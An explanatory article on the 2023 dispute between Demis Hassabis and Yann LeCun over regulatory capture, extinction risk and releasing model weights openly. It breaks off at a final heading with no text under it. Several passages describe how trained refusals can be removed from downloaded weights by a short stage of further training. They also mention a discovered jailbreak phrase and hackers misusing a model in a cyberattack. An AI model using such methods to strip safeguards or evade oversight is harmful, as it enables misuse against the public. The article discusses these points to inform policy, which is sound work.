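# Demis Hassabis's reply to Yann LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, autumn 2023

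## What LeCun accused Hassabis of

On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that the heads of three rival AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were trying to shape AI regulation to their own advantage. Hassabis rejected the charge in a CNBC interview two days later, the day before an international summit on AI safety. The dispute was partly about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity and who would get to build it.

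LeCun is a French computer scientist who proposed in the 1980s that artificial neural networks could imitate the brain. TIME's *Yann LeCun* recounts that the idea was mocked for decades before it became the basis of today's generative AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By 2023 both of them had come to fear the technology, but LeCun had not. He now works at AMI Labs, his new company, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is still unworried. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and in 2023 ran Google DeepMind, which Google formed that year by merging DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He gave up the chief executive's title in August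 2026 to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

Their employers had made opposite decisions about sharing their models. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a language model whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) anyone could download, run and modify. People usually called such a model "open source", but "open model" is more exact because Meta kept Llama 2's training data to itself, as Fast Company Middle East pointed out. Google DeepMind's best models were closed, meaning that Google kept the weights and outsiders could use the models only through its services, such as the chatbot Bard. OpenAI and Anthropic worked the same way. Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology*, quoting Bloomberg,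 described Meta's plan to keep its models free and gain a business advantage from products and services built on them.

The summit made the argument urgent. The UK government had invited politicians, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss frontier models, general-purpose systems that matched or exceeded the most capable of the time. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and a delegation from China's science ministry were due to attend. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety standards. Governments were preparing rules, and both camps had access to people who would write them. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, a reprint of CNBC's story, noted that DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the meeting. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and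 former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reported that Meta's president of global affairs, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, was in London comparing fear of AI to old panics about video games and the bicycle.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the industry it governs, often through rules that only large firms can bear. A small calculation with invented figures shows why a company might ask to be regulated.

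Suppose a government requires every developer of a general-purpose model to hold a licence, and the tests, audits and lawyers needed for it cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. A firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to cover the cost, so it stops developing the model. If these smaller developers would otherwise have taken $50 million a year in profit from the large firm, the rule leaves that firm $40 million a year better off after it pays for its own licence. The firm would gain just as much if all its warnings about the dangers of AI were true.

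The effect of a licensing rule depends on how it is drawn. If only models that cost more than $100 million to train need a licence, the start-up pays nothing. Elon Musk made a similar point that week, writing that the danger lay in "Giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars" and not in a start-up in a garage (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). But a threshold does little for a large company that wants to give away a model above it. If the licence makes the developer answerable for how others use the model, a closed developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Meta was heading for that position. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* predicted that Meta's next model, Llama 3, would reach the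 level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

Sincere people can contribute to regulatory capture. The economic historian Bruce Yandle illustrated this with the Baptist and the bootlegger, who both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptist out of conviction and the bootlegger because it closes the legal shops he competes with. The investor Marc Andreessen had applied the analogy to AI in an essay earlier in 2023. Fortune (2023) considered the analogy worth thinking about, though it found straw men in the rest of the essay. LeCun's accusation also involves both conviction and self-interest.

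### The exchange

LeCun first made the charge in a *Financial Times* interview on 19 October, without naming individuals. He said that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive" and that those who called for it "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He attributed the calls to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that thought only they could be trusted with the technology, and singled out OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "consistently over-optimistic" about how near human-like AI was, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

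LeCun called the fear that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterous". He had used the same word in June for the idea that people might accidentally build a superintelligence that escapes them. This time he gave two reasons, which Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) sets out. First, he argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate; if it did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Second, he said the models of the day could not plan or reason, so a debate about extinction was premature until someone had a design that could learn as well as a cat. Only the second reason depends on how capable the models are, and it has dated as they have changed.

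On 29 October the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". Tegmark thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and von der Leyen for seeing that the case that AI poses an existential risk, made by Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others, could not be "refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". The mention of corporate lobbying was plainly a dig at LeCun's employer, one of the largest corporations in the field.

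LeCun returned the accusation the same day. "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment," he wrote, according to the text DailyAI reproduces, adding that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Strictly, the term refers to an industry capturing its regulator. The Decoder's account of the post names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei, but Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* gives the correct names. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a public statement in May that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside that of nuclear war.

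LeCun then turned to Tegmark. "You, Geoff, and Yoshua", he wrote, meaning Hinton and Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research. CNBC took its headline from the next sentence, in which LeCun addressed Tegmark and his allies about "your fearmongering campaigns". LeCun accused these campaigners of spreading fear, though he did not think they meant to serve anyone's business, and he accused the executives, including Hassabis, of lobbying and making use of that fear. CNBC's report combined the two accusations.

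### The case taken claim by claim

LeCun's argument has four parts, and they do not stand or fall together.

Whether the three leaders were lobbying heavily is a question of fact, which their meetings and written proposals can settle. DeepMind's advice to the British government before the summit is some evidence that they were. But a government that wants to regulate a technology will naturally talk to the people who build it, and such advice may or may not favour the adviser.

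It is much harder to establish that their aim was capture. There was certainly a motive. In an internal Google memo leaked earlier in 2023, the writer warned that open models were faster and "pound-for-pound more capable" than Google's own. The writer said outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. One employee's memo is not company policy, but it does show that somebody inside Google saw free models as serious competition. LeCun's own later remarks, however, count against capture as the aim. On 31 October he had praised Meta as the one big company that was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then said that lying was a big word he had not used, and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", as VentureBeat reported. He thought they were wrong, exaggerated, and believed it was fine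 for them to build such systems but not for the general public. That is a charge of arrogance, and an executive who fits the description would ask for the same rules as a cynical one without aiming at capture.

LeCun's third claim, the one he made with the most feeling, concerned results. If open AI is "regulated out of existence", he wrote, a few companies from the American West Coast and China will control the platforms and with them "people's entire digital diet". He expected people to reach nearly all information through AI assistants, which would come to hold human knowledge and culture. He argued that no single company could collect all of this fairly. It would need contributions from everywhere, much as Wikipedia does, and people will not contribute to a platform that is closed to them. He also asked what closed platforms would mean for democracy and cultural diversity. This argument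 holds even if every executive he named was sincere, since a licensing requirement can ruin a small developer whatever the motive behind it. It is also the part of his case he has held to longest. In 2026 he was still warning against assistants under the "proprietary control of a handful of companies", and compared the need for many assistants to the need for many newspapers and broadcasters, according to CFA Institute (2026). In November of that year he also renewed his accusation about motives, saying that Amodei was "hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models; Anthropic answered that it had never sought a ban, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

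Finally, LeCun held that people can build AI that is safe and under control, and said he had made concrete proposals for doing so. He meant a design he had published in 2022, in which a system uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions that best meet the objectives and guardrails its builders have set. He wrote that AI was not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control"; particular people were making it and could make it well. The rest of his argument depends on this claim, because if nobody knew how to keep a very capable system under control, it might be worth accepting a world in which only a few closely watched firms could build one. Even if safe systems are possible, it does not follow that everyone who downloads a powerful model will build a safe one.

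LeCun did not oppose all regulation. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote on 1 November, and he called it necessary for life-critical uses such as driver assistance. He objected to rules on research and development, above all "arbitrary limits on computation levels", meaning restrictions on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power in training. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made the same distinction that month in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), arguing that governments should regulate a medical device that uses a model but not the engineers who train the model. The distinction is less clear for the release of an open model, which looks like publishing research to the person who uploads it and like supplying a product to whoever builds on it.

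### Ng's charge and Hinton's answer

Ng had independently reached a similar view of the big companies. He told the *Australian Financial Review* at the end of October that some large technology firms would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and he called the licensing of AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He accused no one by name, and said only that he could not read the mind of Altman, once his student at Stanford. In "Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm", a letter in his newsletter, *The Batch*, Ng granted that many of the people worried about AI were sincere, but listed others who gain from fear, including speakers who earn fees and charities that raise funds.

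Some people with no commercial stake in open models shared the suspicion. In May, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists replied to the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and that the industry's signatories had proposed rules that would "further cement their power" (quoted from the text on AI as Normal Technology). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that Big Tech was using a "quasi-religious ideology" to shore up its position, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

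Hinton replied to Ng on 31 October that his resignation from Google that May did not fit the conspiracy theory. "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat," he wrote. LeCun did not dispute Hinton's sincerity, but told him that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business.

The answer is good evidence about Hinton. He left a company that stood to gain from the rules Ng feared, and he kept giving the warning when he had no employer to protect. So at least some of the fear of extinction has nothing to do with hobbling competitors. But the answer does not apply to Hassabis, who had not left. He ran the part of Google whose closed models would face fewer free rivals if governments restricted open ones. His stated beliefs therefore matched his employer's interest, and Hinton's resignation cannot show which of the two motivated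 him. That does not make Hassabis insincere, any more than Meta's plans for Llama make LeCun insincere. The Decoder defended LeCun by arguing that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs, and Hassabis could have made the same argument for himself.

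## Hassabis's reply and his reasons for taking extreme risks seriously

Hassabis answered LeCun on Tuesday 31 October, in an interview with CNBC's Arjun Kharpal. He talked about the risks and made no such defence of his independence. CNBC quoted one sentence of his about the accusation: "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann." His better-known denial that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture is the reporter's paraphrase. In the text that NBC Chicago reprinted, only the words "regulatory capture" are in quotation marks, so it is hard to tell how firmly he put it. "Most of" also leaves room for agreement. LeCun had written that people can build AI that is safe and under control, and Hassabis later told his biographer that he thought so too.

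On 2 November Mint's *DeepMind chief defends AI warning* (2023) reported that Hassabis had hit back at LeCun for saying that he and others were playing up existential risk. Mint described LeCun's post as an attack on leaders who hyped doomsday and so gave ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. Like CNBC, it conflated LeCun's complaint about the campaigners with his charge against the executives, and it presented a quarrel about lobbying as one about whether the danger was real.

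### Three groups of risk

Hassabis told CNBC that there were "probably three buckets" of risk to worry about. The first was near-term harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems. The second was misuse, in which bad actors use a general-purpose technology for purposes its makers never intended. He called this a question of "proliferation" and of who has access. The third was what he called technical AGI risk, the longer-term danger from the systems themselves. It covered whether people can control them, what values and goals to give them, and how to make sure they stick to those goals.

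The grouping matters to the dispute because each kind of risk calls for a different remedy, and the remedies would affect different companies. A duty to label deepfakes would burden both Google and Meta. Limits on access to prevent misuse would most affect open models, because nobody can recall their weights after release. Tests of whether people can control a very advanced system would constrain Google DeepMind itself, provided they applied only to the most capable models. LeCun's suspicion is therefore best supported in the case of misuse, where Hassabis's worry and Google's commercial interest both favor restricting access.

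LeCun's reasoning is also weakest on misuse. His argument from Einstein, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, is about machines, but a person who wants to make a pathogen already has the desire and needs only the help. LeCun could still say that the models of 2023 were too weak to give much help, but that might not be true of later models.

Hassabis has kept to this scheme, though by 2025 he was speaking of two main buckets and left out the near-term harms. According to notes on a later podcast episode, *Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, he separated human misuse from an AI "going off the rails" and said that the two need different solutions. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said that a system built to find cures could find toxins if someone inverted its goals. He called it "a really hard conundrum"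 to give good actors access while keeping bad ones out.

### Why act before the danger is near

Hassabis told CNBC that he did not want the discussion of rules to begin "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He had made the same case at more length a week earlier, in remarks the Guardian published on 24 October. He compared AI with climate change, saying the world had taken too long to coordinate a response and was living with the consequences.

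Hassabis also conceded in that interview that current AI systems "aren't of risk", but said the next few generations might be, once they had "extra capabilities like planning and memory". LeCun was saying that month that the models could not plan or reason. The two men agreed about what the systems of 2023 lacked, but LeCun wanted to put off the debate about extinction until somebody had a working design, while Hassabis thought that the thinking and research should have begun "yesterday, really".

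They disagree here about lead time. If governments need ten years to agree on rules and the dangerous systems are five years away, rules they start on today will arrive five years late. If they wait until somebody has a working design, the delay will be longer. The climate comparison suggests that such a gap is realistic, since 27 years passed between the founding of the UN's climate panel in 1988 and the Paris Agreement. But early rules have a drawback that Hassabis did not discuss with CNBC. Legislators have to guess what the dangerous technology will look like, and if they guess badly, today's small developers will have to comply with rules against a risk that today's models do not pose. The lead-time argument is strong for starting research and talks early, but much weaker for early licensing.

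It is unclear how soon Hassabis expected AGI. The Guardian reported him as saying that it was a long time away, though "we can see the path there". He has since recalled that DeepMind's founders expected in 2010 to need about twenty years, and said that the forecast was roughly on track. That would put AGI around 2030, seven years after the CNBC interview. In 2025 he told Perrigo that it was perhaps five to ten years off and that he was not sure society was ready.

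### What he had said before anyone accused him

LeCun's reading would be much stronger if Hassabis had taken up these worries only when rules came into view, but he had taken them up earlier. In a *Guardian* interview published five days before LeCun's post named him, Hassabis raised the risks of misuse, such as help with bioweapons, and of superintelligent systems. He also said he wanted a "middle way" between his hopes for AI in medicine and science and the need to manage it. The interview is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because LeCun had already told the *Financial Times* on 19 October that people who called for regulation wanted regulatory capture, and Hassabis may have had that in mind.

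An interview Hassabis gave in November 2022 is better evidence, because it took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about language models. TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) is a profile based on that interview. Hassabis told the magazine that AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he urged his competitors to be more careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, and he compared some people in his field to experimentalists who do not realise that they are holding dangerous material.

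The profile also shows DeepMind acting less cautiously under pressure. Early in 2022 it published Chinchilla, research showing that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Its internal ethics board discussed beforehand whether publishing was unethical, since less scrupulous firms might use the result to release stronger systems without guardrails. DeepMind published anyway, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". He also complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the field's research and contribute nothing. His doubts about open publication combined a safety worry with a competitor's grievance, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

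There is also earlier evidence that Hassabis took the risks seriously. He told TIME that he turned down a higher offer from Facebook before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, partly because Google accepted his ethical red lines. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives a less flattering account. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, he said that Hassabis went to see Mark Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along, and lost interest when Zuckerberg proved as excited about 3-D printing as about AI. Both accounts can be true. The most important red line, a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, is no longer in force, and Google sells AI services to the American and Israeli armed forces. Hassabis denied to Perrigo that he had compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that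 the principle of weighing benefit against harm had not changed.

Mallaby also recounts an exchange from before the sale, in which Elon Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, bases much of his case against the capture theory on similar history, arguing that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. The Musk story does not quite fit, because Hassabis was already running DeepMind. But DeepMind was then a start-up, more than a decade away from its first AI product by Mallaby's reckoning, and it had no market for a regulator to protect.

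Mallaby thinks that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely". His judgement deserves some weight because he interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and spoke to about a hundred other people. But he takes a side in the underlying dispute, having said at the same event that governments should not allow open models. He also raised the objection that Hassabis calls AI dangerous but keeps making it more powerful. When ChatGPT took off, Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war". Mallaby tentatively defends him by arguing that nothing would improve if he left for a professorship, since the other laboratories would carry on.

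### One letter refused, one statement signed

Hassabis's public choices in the spring of 2023 are further evidence of what he believed. In March the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hassabis refused to sign it, though some press reports say he did. In May he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. His fullest explanation of both decisions is in *The Infinity Machine*, but he gave it to a biographer from memory, when he also knew the arguments that had been made since.

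Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". He argued that only the people who signed would stop, when the whole world would have to, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He added that a pause could make matters worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a programmer in a garage would have the power of a data centre when research resumed, and there would be far more competitors.

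That second argument works much better against a ten-year pause than against the six-month pause in the letter. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only about 19 per cent in six months, which is too little to let someone in a garage do work that needs a data centre. His first objection, that a halt by a few signatories achieves little, is stronger against the letter as written.

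He also told Mallaby there was "maybe" some hope in the existing race, because there were only a few leading actors "and we all know each other". After a moratorium, he said, the world would depend on "random actors". He meant this as a point about safety, and it is a reasonable one, since a few laboratories can reach an understanding more easily than thousands can. But a field led by a few laboratories is also very close to the outcome LeCun feared. LeCun was wrong if he thought Hassabis must be hiding a commercial motive behind the talk of danger, but he was right that Hassabis saw an advantage in having few builders.

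Hassabis said he "thought long and hard" before signing the extinction statement and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. Nobody knew the probability or the timescale, he said, but the risk was not zero. He added that the statement would have been unnecessary "if there hadn't been people like Yann LeCun" saying there was nothing to worry about.

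Hassabis's recollection partly matches what he said at the time. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he and others had signed "to give credibility to that being a reasonable thing to discuss". The later account adds LeCun's name, which would have come readily to mind after the public quarrel that autumn. LeCun thought he was responding to a campaign of warnings. If Hassabis's memory is accurate, LeCun had this partly backwards, since Hassabis signed one of those warnings in response to him.

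### The argument against LeCun's optimism

In the same passage of the biography, Hassabis explains where he thinks LeCun goes wrong. He agrees that there may well be a safe way to build advanced AI, and even that control could turn out to be easier than people expected. But he does not understand how LeCun concludes from this that people will build it that way.

One gap is knowledge. "We don't yet know what that safe way is," Hassabis said. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes independent support from an October 2023 position paper, with Hinton and Bengio as its first authors, which warned that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". LeCun's 2022 proposal does not close this gap, because its design had not been tested.

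The other gap would remain even if LeCun's design worked perfectly. Hassabis asked what would stop "half the world building it the wrong way". An invented example shows why this troubles him. Suppose ten developers can build a very powerful system, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of using the safe design. The chance that all ten use it is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 per cent. With fifty developers, it falls below 8 per cent. On this view, every additional developer adds risk, even if most of them mean well. Hassabis applies the same reasoning to open release. It also explains why, when asked whether DeepMind would work with China, he told CNBC that "we have to talk to everyone at this stage".

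LeCun's shortest answer came in a public debate with Bengio: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." That does not answer the objection, which is about people outside LeCun's "we". His post of 29 October gave a fuller answer, putting his trust in "a combination of forces: people's creativity, democracy, market forces, and product regulations". In other words, customers avoid products that hurt them, and governments can forbid the sale of those that hurt others. This is how most dangerous technologies became tolerable. It also shows that the arithmetic above assumes a single unsafe system is enough for disaster. If the many safe systems can contain the one bad one, having more builders may even help.

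LeCun has long held that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that reaching it will take a different architecture, of the kind he proposes. If he is right, the people who build "the wrong way" will mostly fail to build anything powerful enough to fear. This is his best answer because it doesn't depend on everyone behaving well. But somebody could take his architecture and leave out the guardrails. His answer also relies heavily on a technical forecast about language models, which have since learned to plan and to work on their own for long stretches. Even a run of incidents involving rogue AI had not changed LeCun's mind when Forlini interviewed him in autumn 2026.

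Neither Hassabis nor LeCun offers a figure for the risk. Hassabis told Perrigo that with Turing Award winners on both sides, "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk", and that the right answer lay somewhere in the middle. He is right that the risk can't yet be quantified, but it doesn't follow that the answer lies in the middle, because one side may simply be right. His case for taking extreme risks seriously doesn't depend on that claim, since being unable to rule out a catastrophe is reason enough to fund research into preventing one.

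### The quarrel over "general intelligence"

The disagreement resumed in December 2025, when LeCun was leaving Meta. He said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence only seems general to us, and that we are poor at chess, for example, because we cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

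Hassabis used "universal intelligence" to mean a system that is best at everything, and he agreed that no finite system can be. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, so any practical system has to specialise somewhat. He defined generality by what a system could learn. He wrote that a general architecture can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to that. He also found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

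This is the 2023 dispute in more abstract terms. One of Hassabis's three groups of risk is about AGI, and that group looks confused if the idea of general intelligence makes no sense. But the definition matters less than either man's tone suggested. LeCun accepts that machines will reach human level, and a machine with only human specialisations, running in thousands of copies, would raise the same problem of control whatever anyone called it. The two men also disagreed less about hype than the exchange implied. LeCun said that people who expected AGI within a year or two were deluded. Hassabis expected it to take longer than that, and he had complained to Perrigo earlier in the year that others were watering down the definition of AGI, in some cases to raise money.

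### What Hassabis did not answer

These reasons answer the claim that extreme risk is a pretext. LeCun had also alleged heavy lobbying, and on that point CNBC reported only Hassabis's general disagreement and a paraphrased denial. Hassabis did not say how often DeepMind met ministers and officials, which rules it favoured, or whether it had asked for licences that smaller developers would struggle to get. Lobbying was a fair subject to raise with him that week in particular because, according to Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis had suggested to Rishi Sunak that Britain should host the summit that opened at Bletchley Park the next morning.

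## Hassabis on releasing powerful models openly

Hassabis and LeCun's policies conflict on open release, because a government cannot let developers publish the weights of their most powerful models and also keep those models away from dangerous people. LeCun wanted developers to be free to publish, but Hassabis wanted someone to solve the problem of misuse first. Their disagreement about extinction risk did not have to cause such a conflict.

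In October 2023 Hassabis described what he called "proliferation" to the Guardian as the unsolved problem of how to restrict bad actors while enabling good uses, and he had no solution of his own. He does not appear to have called for a ban on open models, then or since. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who is Hassabis's biographer, gave his own view that open models are "ridiculously dangerous". Later in the interview he mentioned Hassabis's wish for an international body to oversee AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and then listed what its policy would include, beginning with "no open source, at least not for big models". That item could be mistaken for Hassabis's view, but Mallaby did not attribute it to him.

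### Why nobody can recall a model

A company that runs a closed model can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who get round the refusals. It can also fix flaws in the model. Mallaby told Mounk that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, once found a phrase that unlocked forbidden behaviour in all the leading language models. The institute told the companies, and they fixed the flaw for everyone at once.

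Almost none of this works on a downloaded copy. Screening and account checks run on the company's servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't use. The developer can publish a repaired version, but someone who wants to use the flaw will keep the old file. The refusals trained into the model remain, but anyone with the weights can train them out. Developers usually add refusals in a late, fairly short stage of training by showing the model examples of requests it should turn down. Someone else can run another short stage with examples of the model complying, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and the model will keep most of its knowledge.

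Google has run into the problem with Gemma, its family of open models. It removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after the model made up defamatory statements. In a letter to Google's chief executive, US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) objected that this did not address the risk from a model that she said more than 200 million people had downloaded. (Google counts downloads, so the number of people is probably smaller.) Defamation is a minor harm compared with a pathogen, but Google had no more control over the downloaded copies than it would over copies of a more dangerous model.

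Closed models are not safe either. Mallaby's example of a successful shutdown is a cyberattack in Mexico, in which hackers relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude until the companies noticed and cut them off. Mallaby says the hackers had by then accessed nearly everybody's electoral records. Cutting off a user limits the damage, but somebody has to notice the misuse first. Weights can also leak. Hassabis himself has said that rogue states have a strong incentive to steal them, and a thief could use a stolen model as freely as an open one.

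### LeCun's case for openness

LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI. He also thought the best way to develop it safely was to keep it open-source and transparent, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

The technology industry made that argument at more length in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed. The letter argues that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It adds that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those the attackers use.

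The argument is strong for research, because scientists can study a model's inner workings if they have its weights, but not if they only pay for access. The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When volunteers find a bug in a free program, nearly all its users want it fixed, but if they find that a model will help with a weapon, the users of most concern are those who want that help to remain available.

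The claim about defenders is also in doubt. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a ban on open models, declined to sign the letter and wrote that broad access was "at least as likely" to help attackers more than defenders. Amodei has a financial interest because he sells closed models, but Forlini found an interest among the signatories too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

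Hassabis fully accepts LeCun's argument that openness speeds up progress. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source" and said that publishing "clearly" made progress go faster, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. LeCun treats this as a strong reason for openness, but Hassabis considers it a mixed blessing because he also thinks the technology is moving faster than anybody's understanding of it.

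LeCun has mostly answered the question about bad actors by doubting the evidence. Late in 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher rules. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In June 2026 he compared restrictions on AI to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He was defending foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models, so he evidently applies this principle to more than models with downloadable weights. Unlike a book, though, an AI agent can carry out an attack as well as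 explain it.

### Ghahramani's answer to the Lords

On 21 November 2023, a House of Lords committee asked two AI developers, including Google DeepMind, whether they were open-source or closed-source. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, replied that it was "a bit complex", according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said that Google had built itself on open-source software and had made many open models, but that there were good reasons for caution about which ones to open. He said there was "not really a dichotomy", because a company could also give regulators and public bodies access through an API, which lets outsiders use a model while it stays on the company's servers.

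He was right that access comes in degrees, and a regulator with a good API can test a model's behaviour thoroughly without a copy of it. But Hassabis was worried about whether a company can still cut people off, which is a yes-or-no question. An API offers LeCun some of the scrutiny he wanted, but it does not spread power at all, because the company still decides who gets access and on what terms. The other witness, Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, complained that businesses were being asked to depend on functions behind an API that they could neither inspect nor run on their own premises.

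Later in the session, Ghahramani returned to open models while discussing copyright. Google lets publishers keep their material out of its training data, and because developers regularly retrain their models, a publisher's refusal can take effect in the next version. But a released model keeps what it has learned, and people "can do whatever they want" with it, he said. He also doubted that openness would reveal as much as its supporters hoped. Someone could know all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters, he said, and still not know how the finished product affected its users.

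### From a question to a delay

Early in 2024, Hassabis said in an interview (Patel's *Demis Hassabis*) that supporters of open source had to explain how to stop individuals or rogue states from repurposing general-purpose models for harm. "I don't know what the answer is to that," he said, and he had not heard a compelling one from people who wanted to open everything. He thought there had to be "some balance" but did not know where it lay.

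Hassabis said his doubts were about releasing general-purpose models. He was proud that Google DeepMind had published many specialised systems, including AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast. The distinction makes sense, since a general model's uses depend on who is using it, whereas a weather model only forecasts the weather.

In 2024 he also suggested that one way to strike the balance could be for open releases to trail the frontier by about a year. With such a delay, the newest capabilities would first appear only in closed models. Developers could see how people used them, and cut off the worst users, before anyone released them openly, which cannot be undone.

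Google's practice is close to this but not the same. It released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and has kept its strongest models, the Gemini series, closed. Gemma is a separate family for people to run on their own machines, not a Gemini model released after a year. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, the fourth generation is built from the same research as Gemini 3, under a licence that lets anyone modify the models and sell what they make. By August 2026 people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. It would be hard to call Google an enemy of open models given those figures, but it has opened the models that compete least with what it sells.

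Hassabis's question about bad actors hardly changed over these years. He raised it with Axios in Paris, adding that agents, systems that act by themselves, would be more useful than earlier models and so more dangerous in the wrong hands. In June 2025, *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* quoted him still asking it. He told Mallaby that it has no answer. He may have meant that nobody has found one or that nobody ever will, and only the second would be a reason to give up on open frontier models altogether.

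### Where Hassabis and Google stand in 2026

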